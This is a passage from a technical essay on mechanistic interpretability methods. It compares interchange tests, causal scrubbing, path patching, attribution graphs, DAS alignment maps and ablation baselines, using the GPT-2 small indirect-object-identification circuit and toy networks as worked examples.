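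To run an interchange test, researchers have to turn the prose into a complete rule for the output, one that covers combinations of values that no single prompt produces. "The S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid the repeated name" doesn't specify the output when the position signal points to Mary and the identity signal points to John. Wang and colleagues could say which signal had the stronger effect only after measuring it. An interchange test would have required them to predict the result beforehand, and so to turn an account of location or content into an account of the algorithm.

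Causal scrubbing can work without that rule. For example, the hypotheses about induction heads did not predict the next token, so an interchange test would have had no predicted token to compare with the model's output.

Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations of components that the prose account leaves out, so the tester has to take a position on what those components do. An interchange test leaves them running on the base input. Someone using one to test the S-Inhibition Heads would not have to decide whether the MLPs matter or how the signal reached the heads. An account can therefore pass an interchange test while leaving most of the network unexplained, as long as the variables it names behave as described.

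## Choosing the components, subspaces and paths a claim refers to

An interchange test also requires choosing where in the network to make each swap, and prose accounts tend to describe that place loosely. For example, the phrase "head 9.9 copies the name" refers to one of the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. This head computes 64 numbers at every token position, and later layers can use them by many routes. The phrase could be about all of these positions, numbers and routes or only a few of them, and each reading would take a different experiment to refute.

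| Unit | What "head 9.9 copies the name" then asserts |
|---|---|
| Whole head | Swapping everything the head outputs, at all positions, moves the model towards the other prompt's name |
| Head at one token position | Only its output at the last token matters, so the rest can come from any prompt |
| Edge | The connection from the head to the logits carries the name |
| Full path | The name travels from the token "Mary" through the head's values to the logits |
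| Neuron or single coordinate | One of the 64 numbers identifies the name |
| Linear subspace | Some directions among the 64 dimensions identify the name, and the others can come from any prompt |
| Learned feature | The head passes on a feature that a separately trained model has found, such as one for "Mary" |

Swapping the whole head is easiest, but it also replaces anything else the head carries. Swapping a whole MLP layer is coarser still, since each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

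A unit can also be too small. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for the right name in the outputs of the layer 9 heads. Leaving out head 9.9 hurt the result more than leaving out any other head. But swapping the name in head 9.9 alone gave an IIA of 0%, and they needed up to 11 of the 12 heads to get close to the layer's best score. This counts against the claim that head 9.9 determines the answer on its own, though the head may still copy the name without raising the name's logit enough to change the answer.

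### Edges, paths and direct effects

Patching a head changes what every later component reads from it. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through other components, and its indirect effect is the part that other components pass on. Path patching separates the two. In the original version, Wang and colleagues tested the connection from a sender head to a receiver in three steps:

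1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a donor prompt, and store the heads' outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the donor prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Record the value the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measures direct effects on the logits by making the final residual stream the receiver. It freezes only the attention heads and lets the MLPs recompute, so its "direct" effect includes paths that pass through MLPs. Freezing the MLPs too would test a narrower claim, even if the result were also called a direct effect.

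Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the stream. The output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$, in which $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. The test goes as follows:

1. Give each path its own copy of the input, as causal scrubbing does: $G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$.
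2. Divide the paths into important and unimportant ones.
3. Draw a reference input for the important paths and a single counterfactual input for all the unimportant ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from its normal value on the reference input, and average this over many pairs of inputs.
5. Divide by the average movement when every path gets the counterfactual input, and subtract the result from 1. This gives the proportion explained.

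In a made-up example, let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square it, with 1 as the reference input and 2 as the counterfactual. The normal output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Suppose we hypothesize that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, so we change only $x_3$. The output becomes 25 + 2 + 1 = 28, which is 16 more than normal. Changing all four copies would give 42, which is 30 more than normal. On this pair, the hypothesis explains 1 − 16/30, or about 47%.

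We can see from the same numbers why a node and a path are different units. Patching the first layer's output everywhere raises the result by 18, of which 2 is the direct effect and 16 goes through $f_1$. An experiment on the whole node would measure only the total of 18. These two effects sum to the total because the network adds the two branches at the end. Effects inside $f_1$ aren't additive, since changing $x_2$ alone adds 7 and changing $x_3$ alone adds 16, but changing both adds 27 rather than 23.

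A set of paths can express any claim about a set of nodes, and many claims that nodes cannot express, but the description is longer. For one line from a pop song, the textbook account of induction required 15 paths, 13 of them because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let the previous-token head read the current token or any earlier one.

Path patching also only partly tests the claim that head 9.9 "copies" a name. It involves changing the paths considered unimportant and checking that the output stays the same. This can support the claim that information reaches the logits through the head, but it doesn't test whether that information is a name. An interchange test instead involves changing an important activation and checking for a predicted new output.

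### Learned features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons are a finer unit, but many are hard to label because they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second model to re-express the activations as a small number of active features, which are easier to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built circuit accounts from such features.

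They started with a replacement model. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs' outputs, using features that read the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. When they put features in place of the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or found very easy.)

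A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, so for each prompt they made a local version that matches exactly. They froze the attention patterns and the scaling in the normalisation steps at the original model's values, then added back whatever the features had failed to reproduce. In the resulting attribution graph, these leftovers appear as error nodes, alongside nodes for the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge is

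$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target on that prompt. The total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph leaves their origin unexplained. The exact match with the original model is not evidence for the account either, because the error nodes guarantee it.

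The full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically pruned nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduced the explained behaviour by 20% but could still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They then grouped features by hand into named supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D matters here, though the differences between the features might matter on another prompt. The researchers also tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

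A supernode diagram is therefore close to a prose account, and it needs a test on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its usual value, inserted the change into the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and checked whether the other supernodes and the output changed as expected from the diagram's arrows. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" supernode, consistent with the diagram.

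They did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59. In their account, one pathway computes the last digit and others estimate the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the split between the two kinds of pathway better than they support the exact arithmetic.

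Ameisen and colleagues report that their intervention results generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. Two of their choices make this check more lenient than it looks. In the acronym experiments, they chose the range of layers that most suppressed the output for each supernode. They also froze attention patterns during the interventions, so the check could not reveal effects that work by changing attention.

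In the name task, an attribution graph of this kind has no node for head 9.9, whose copying would be part of the edges from "Mary" to the output. Because attention is frozen, the graph would not explain why the head attends to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the main point of Wang and colleagues' account. A later version, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graph.

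Other groups have since reproduced and extended the method, and their results are collected on Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate the grouping by recording how features respond to prompts that vary one concept at a time. On two circuits for recalling capital cities, the grouped graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53. This score is roughly the share of influence on the output that runs through the graph's features, so almost half of the influence ran outside them.

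Critics question whether learned features are the right units. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), intervening on one feature often affects several behaviours and may work on one input but fail on a similar one. Different features can also influence the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to decide which is the real cause. Lin and Liu add that claims about features assume the training procedure has found the model's own units. They cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder, a related kind of feature-finding model, were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

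Most of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't directly refute attribution graphs. But a transcoder's features also depend on its size and training data. A formal hypothesis about "the Mary feature" should name the trained dictionary the feature comes from, because another dictionary may not contain it.

### When a direction works through a dormant pathway

A researcher can also use DAS to look for a suitable direction without training a dictionary. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can control the output as predicted even if the model does not normally use it.

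Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. The output always equals $x$, which comes from the third hidden value. The first value is causally disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is 0 on every input.

Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the diagonal between the first two values:

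| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source input | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output matches the source's, as if the patch had replaced $h_3$, but $h_3$ still holds 1. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value and, because it moves along a diagonal, adds part of that difference to the dormant value. Patching either value alone would not have changed the output. The false gender feature described earlier works in much the same way.

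Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP for the position of the repeated name. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers but has no important role in the known circuit. For comparison, they searched the residual stream after layer 8, which the position signal has to pass through. The patches were meant to make the model choose the repeated name.

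| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A figure above 100% means that the model gave the repeated name the higher logit on average. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the logit difference, while replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of the difference. Removing the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero eliminated most of this effect. Such parts are easy to find, because those weights map 3,072 dimensions to 768 and so send at least three-quarters of them to zero. The residual-stream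 direction passed the same check. The patch must not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway, an assumption that Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity.

Wu and colleagues agree that the phenomenon occurs but object to calling it an "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. In the toy network, even the obviously correct direction, $h_3$ alone, has one. When they removed the disconnected part and repeated the patch from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8, so the check seems to reject the correct direction.

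That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, whereas the patch that Makelov and colleagues define uses a vector of length 1. With the length corrected to 1, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. The illusory diagonal also passes, because the toy has a single output and both directions leave the same remainder. The toy illustrates the problem well, but it can't show whether the check works.

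Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a null result, and argue that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without having an important effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2 small is rarely that close to a tie on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, so the patch reduced it by roughly 1.6, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together would reliably change the answer. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Any direction that simply makes the model return the source's answer could pass that test.

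The remaining dispute is about what counts as a unit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy model are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. But the claim that "the layer 8 MLP passes on the position" already treats the two as separate, and the table is good evidence against that claim. The table doesn't rule out the weaker claim that this direction *can* influence the model's answer.

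### How flexible an alignment map may be

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Some networks seem to store information in curved or otherwise non-linear ways, which is a reason to allow more flexible alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, as in ordinary interchange interventions, and rests on five assumptions:

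- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof works roughly as follows. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, store it in one coordinate and keep the remaining information in the spare ones. After a swap, the map can convert the coordinates back into activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect the map carries out the algorithm, so a perfect IIA is not evidence that the network carries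 it out.

To see whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used small invertible neural networks as alignment maps. One task was the comparison of two pairs described earlier. IIA dropped in the third layer of a trained network when the maps were rotations, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results are no longer easy to separate there. The drop disappeared when the maps were invertible networks. The invertible networks also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

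For the name task, Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters could be mapped onto a simple algorithm that picks a name based on the order of the names. Flexible maps achieved 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, even though the theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

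Sutter and colleagues largely accept the objection that the flexible maps are overfitting. They prove that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The maps worked on held-out prompts, but IIA was low when the training and test prompts shared no names. A real signal for name order should not depend on which names appear, so testing on new names exposes many false alignments that an ordinary held-out set would not reveal.

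Restricting the map to rotations also helps, but it assumes something about how the network stores information that IIA can't confirm. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP was linear, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

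A formal hypothesis therefore has to specify the kind of map it allows (single neurons, rotations, or a non-linear network of a stated size), the layer and token position where the map applies, and how many dimensions it may swap. It also has to specify which inputs the researcher will fit the map on and which new inputs it must work on. For the name task, the hypothesis might read: "After layer 8, at the last token, one direction encodes whether the repeated name came first. We will find this direction with a rotation fitted on one set of names. It must work on a separate set, keep most of its effect when we remove its disconnected part, and score far better than a direction found by the same search on an untrained model."

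## What each ablation baseline asserts

A hypothesis is a claim that a few named components matter and the rest of the network is irrelevant. To test it, researchers replace the activations of all other components. The replacement value, called the ablation baseline, determines what "this component does not matter" means. Below, $a(x)$ is a component's normal activation on input $x$, $\tilde a$ is the replacement, $D$ is the task's dataset, $R$ is a reference set the researcher builds for the task, and $x'$ is a randomly drawn input.

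| Baseline | Replacement | What "this component does not matter" means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\tilde a = 0$ | The behaviour survives without anything the component writes, including what it writes on every input |
| Dataset mean | $\tilde a = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[a(x')]$ | The component could write its average value every time |
| Mean over a task-specific set | $\tilde a = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim R}[a(x')]$ | The component only has to supply what is typical of $R$ |
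| Resampling | $\tilde a = a(x'),\ x'\sim D$ | The behaviour does not depend on which input the activation came from |
| Matched counterfactual | $\tilde a = a(\pi(x))$ | The behaviour does not depend on the details that differ between $x$ and its partner prompt $\pi(x)$ |
| Gaussian noise | $\tilde a = a(x)+\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | The behaviour tolerates random errors of this size around the true value |
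| Optimal constant | $\tilde a = \arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,L(M_c(x), M(x))$ | Some fixed value works as well as the real one |

In the last row, $M_c(x)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures how far that is from the normal output $M(x)$. Li and Janson (2024) introduced this baseline in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and compared it with the others.

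Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the averaged inputs. On the name task, every prompt calls for a name, so a component that signals "a name comes next" can look irrelevant under a mean over name prompts and essential under zero ablation. Because a mean keeps what its inputs share, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names instead of the original prompts. Averaging separately at each token position preserves positional information, while pooling over all positions removes it.

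### Three small networks

In each of the networks below, we ablate one component and measure the average squared difference between the new output and the normal one.

- Sum: the component holds 9 or 11 with equal probability, and the network adds it to everything else.
- Backup: the answer is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two components both hold it. The network outputs the first component's value unless that value is 0, in which case it outputs the second's. We ablate the first.
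- Size only: the component holds +1 or −1 at random, regardless of the answer. The network squares this value and multiplies it by the answer, which it gets from elsewhere.

| Baseline | Sum | Backup | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the Backup network, the first component looks useless under mean ablation and important under resampling. Its mean is 0, which happens to be the value that switches the network to the second component, so the output is always right. Resampling gives the first component the wrong sign half the time. The output is then off by 2, a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2.

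Both results are correct. The network could work without the first component, but on every ordinary input it uses that component and not the other. The claim "the first component plays no role" would have passed the mean-ablation test, even though it misdescribes how the network normally works.

The Size only network shows the opposite problem. The component carries no information about the answer, and resampling correctly shows that the network works with any of the component's usual values. Replacing the component's value with its mean breaks the network, because the mean is 0, a value the component never takes.

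### Redwood's three arguments against zero and the mean

Chan and colleagues prefer resampling because they want to test a claim about the model as it is. In their view, fixing a component at zero or its mean replaces the model with a slightly different one. They give three ways this can mislead.

Their first argument is that replacing activations with zero or the mean can push the model away from its normal activations in an unprincipled way. For instance, if a component's usual activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle. The Size only network fails for this reason.

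They also argue that mean ablation can affect measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives larger answers when some irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on inputs where the model already guesses too high and improves predictions where it guesses too low, though neither result reflects information that the component carries.

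Chan and colleagues' last argument is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. Their example is a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model has learned to use a third module whenever the second is off, so fixing the second at zero, or at its mean when that is zero, seems to confirm that it was irrelevant. The Backup network is a numerical version of this example. Chan and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but GPT-2 small does contain Backup Name Mover Heads, so this general kind of compensation occurs in a real model.

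### Why OpenAI's researchers used the mean anyway

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the opposite choice. To find a circuit, the OpenAI researchers trained a mask that kept some units and froze every other unit at its average over the pretraining data, which was Python code. They then looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss. This baseline is demanding because an average over Python code in general preserves much less of what the task's prompts have in common than an average over those prompts would.

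The researchers concede that their mean-ablation test is "strictly weaker" than causal scrubbing, which would let an irrelevant unit take any value it has during pretraining. That ordering doesn't hold in every possible network (Size only passes under resampling and fails under the mean), but it fits the earlier result that resampling harmed their circuits much more than the mean did.

They reply to Redwood that moving the model outside its normal range matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant units, and in that case it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. They also argue that unpredictable effects probably add noise and make circuits look larger than they are, so these effects are unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is. I find these replies reasonable for a project that measures success by how small its circuits are, but less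 helpful for someone who wants to know whether a particular component matters.

To check for the problem of missing variation, the researchers ablated the circuit, left everything else running, and found that performance collapsed. In the Backup network, this check would expose a false circuit that contained only the second component, because removing that component changes nothing. It would not expose a false circuit that also contained the output node, because removing the output node destroys the behaviour whichever component feeds that node. The researchers say only that the check makes the problem less likely.

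They also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than patching between matched prompts. In the code-completion example described earlier, patching missed the copying of the variable name. Averaging over all the pretraining data erases the name, so the circuit has to include the copying. In early experiments, patching gave good scores more easily, but the circuits were unsatisfying. This is a good argument against matched counterfactuals for that task, but not against resampling from random Python code, which would erase the name too. The researchers agree that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

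### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson explain why baselines give different results by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is damage from the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or leave the model with contradictory signals. They argue that only deletion should count when the goal is to measure what the component contributed.

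They define a total ablation as one whose replacement is independent of the input. Zero, the mean and resampling all qualify. Among total ablations, the optimal constant always does the least damage, and the proof is short. Let $g(c)$ be the average damage from fixing the component at $c$. A random replacement amounts to choosing a constant at random, so its average damage is an average of values of $g$, which cannot be lower than the minimum:

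$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\,[g(\tilde a)] \;\ge\; \min_c g(c)$$

Any damage above this minimum must be spoofing, because the best constant gives the model no information about the input either. The proof doesn't cover matched counterfactuals, because $\pi(x)$ depends on $x$ and can carry useful information about it. Adding noise to an activation is also only a partial ablation, because the original value is still part of the sum.

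On the name task, Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their definition, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation was therefore spoofing. The optimal constant did 88.9% as much damage as the matched counterfactual, and the two methods ranked components in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation).

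The difference was also large for whole circuits. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal constants had 62% lower loss than the best under means and 88% lower than the best under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared better under optimal constants, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Under the other baselines, smaller circuits had 84 to 85% lower loss than the hand-found one. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their baseline, because a circuit built from a detailed understanding of the model should score well.

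For any fixed circuit, the best constants by definition do at least as well as any other total ablation, so a lower loss isn't evidence by itself. A constant trained on the task can also supply whatever the task always requires, such as the signal that a name comes next. In the Backup network, the optimal constant gives the first component a score of 0. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without a component, while Redwood asks whether the model depends on the information in it. Calling the difference "spoofing" suits Li and Janson's question, but in the Backup network this spoofing reveals which component the model uses.

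The constant can be computed in different ways. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent to match the full model's predictions. For circuits, they can train the constants together with the choice of connections. Mueller and colleagues train each component's constant separately, leaving the other components intact, to minimise the error on the task's correct answers. They then use these constants to search for circuits, but a constant that works best when one component is ablated may not work best when hundreds are.

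### Noise as a baseline

Gaussian noise is best known from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. They add noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which makes the model less likely to answer "Paris". They then restore groups of activations to their normal values and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

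Chan and colleagues object that such noise takes the model outside its normal range and may have no effect where the activations are much larger than the noise. In GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson tested replacing the subject's vectors with a trained constant instead. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% normally, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore spread the apparent effect over more of the network, which would matter a great deal to a claim about location.

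### How the IOI circuit's score moved

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined how much ablation choices had shaped published results. It compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

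Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that the logit difference of the circuit alone was 87% of the full model's. They had ablated whole heads outside the circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where those heads have no role in the account. They replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over about seven three-name prompts per template. Miller and colleagues varied the test as follows.

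| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Resample from three-name prompts instead of averaging them | Lower (statistically significant for heads, but not for connections) |
| Ignore the token positions given in the account | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher with every increase |
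| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best fits their claim ablates connections and distinguishes between positions. The median score on that test was well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit did better at the task than the model it was supposed to reproduce.

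A plausible explanation for the effect of the reference set's size is that a mean over a few prompts is partway between resampling and a true mean, so it still contains traces of particular names. In the Sum network, averaging over $n$ randomly drawn inputs gives an expected error of $1 + 1/n$, which is 2 for a single input (ordinary resampling), 1.14 for seven and 1.01 for a hundred.

Averages also hid large differences between prompts. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

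They found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes Python documentation with the right argument name, and it scored much higher under means than under resampling when they ablated connections. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model with means left it at about 33%, as expected from guessing. Resampling instead gave 0%, both for the whole model and for the circuit, because the donor prompt always named someone from a different sport. The replacement had not just removed the answer but supplied a wrong one. (The original researchers wanted only to locate where the recall happens, so this doesn't refute them.)

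The clearest case is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same on every input. Zero ablation destroys that information but resampling preserves it, so the connection is needed only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had taken the connections needed under zero ablation as the true circuit when they tested three search algorithms based on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

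For this model, deciding whether working out the position is part of the task resolves the disagreement. The IOI scores are harder to explain this way, because several of the changes left the task and the replacement prompts the same.

### Checks from 2026

Researchers now often rerun a result under a second baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five language models on six tasks, replacing their activations with zeros and then with means over corrupted prompts. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.97. Their main conclusion, that such circuits are not specific to one task, held under both baselines. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlations were lower (0.80 and 0.86, depending on how they found the circuit).

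To find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads by how much more they matter once the Name Mover Heads are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four baselines: zeros, means, resampled activations, and random values drawn to match each head's usual mean and spread. Ablating one head at a time scored lower and varied more with the baseline, from 0.603 to 0.753.

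Other results are less reassuring. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports on circuits that researchers found by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from corrupted prompts. When they used mean activations instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation fell to 0.00 accuracy in two models but still reached 0.92 in a third. Circuits that stayed accurate under a different baseline generally included most of the network. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to low-resource languages, the selected heads still mattered when researchers ablated with zeros instead of means, but the scores for keeping only a chosen set of heads became more variable. In one model, a comparison set scored highly on several languages when kept alone, even though removing it did much less harm than removing the selected heads.

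These checks suggest that the choice of baseline matters more when a test replaces more of the model. Li and Subramani removed relatively few components and left the rest of the model running, as did Gong and colleagues, and their conclusions barely depended on the baseline. Results changed more when researchers kept a small circuit and replaced nearly everything else, as Miller and colleagues had also done, which is the usual way to test whether a circuit is sufficient. We should expect this difference if each replacement adds a little false information and a test makes hundreds of them at once. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the replacement, instead of assuming that one circuit is correct under every replacement.

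### Writing the baseline into the hypothesis

A formal hypothesis must give a formula for the replacement and specify the set of inputs it is computed from. For a mean, it must state how many inputs the researcher averages and whether each token position has its own average. For resampling, it must state which components share a donor input. The hypothesis must also list what the replacement overwrites, because testing a claim about connections at particular positions requires overwriting those connections at those positions.

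The baseline can also affect how a score is calculated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses mean ablation throughout, defines faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average performance of the circuit $C$, the full model $M$ or the model with everything ablated ($\varnothing$). Changing the baseline changes both the circuit's performance and the zero point of the scale, so a score of 0.8 under means is not comparable to 0.8 under resampling.

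Finally, the hypothesis should specify what it takes for granted. If the heads outside the IOI circuit are replaced with their averages over three-name prompts, the account covers only how GPT-2 small chooses between two names once the context calls for a name. To claim that the same 26 heads also make the model produce a name at all, a researcher would have to replace the other heads with zeros or with averages over ordinary text, and the circuit might then need more heads.

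## Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality are different claims

After choosing a baseline, a researcher must choose what to ablate. Ablating everything outside the IOI circuit tests whether its 26 heads can do the name task alone, while ablating the 26 heads tests whether the model can do it without them. A circuit can pass either test and fail the other, and a circuit that passes both can still be missing heads.

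| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the circuit can produce the behaviour alone | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Necessity: the model cannot produce the behaviour without the circuit | Ablate the circuit and leave the rest running | The behaviour fails |
| Completeness: the circuit includes everything that contributes, including backups | Ablate the same part of the circuit in the isolated circuit and in the full model, for many choices of part | Circuit and model still behave alike |
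| Minimality: every component in the circuit contributes | For each component, look for other components whose removal makes it matter | Every component matters after some removal |

### The formulas and the IOI results

Wang and colleagues turned three of these claims into numbers. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit $C$ run normally and every other head outputs its mean, and let $M$ be the full model. Their measure of sufficiency is the faithfulness gap,

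$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap for the IOI circuit was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, which gives the figure of 87% faithfulness.

For a circuit to be complete, it must also match the model when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with the heads in $K$ ablated as well". If $K$ is empty, this is just the faithfulness gap. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the formula requires the model without its circuit to do as badly as a model with every head ablated, which is a test of necessity. A complete circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary. The converse doesn't hold, because the subsets in between can reveal missing parts.

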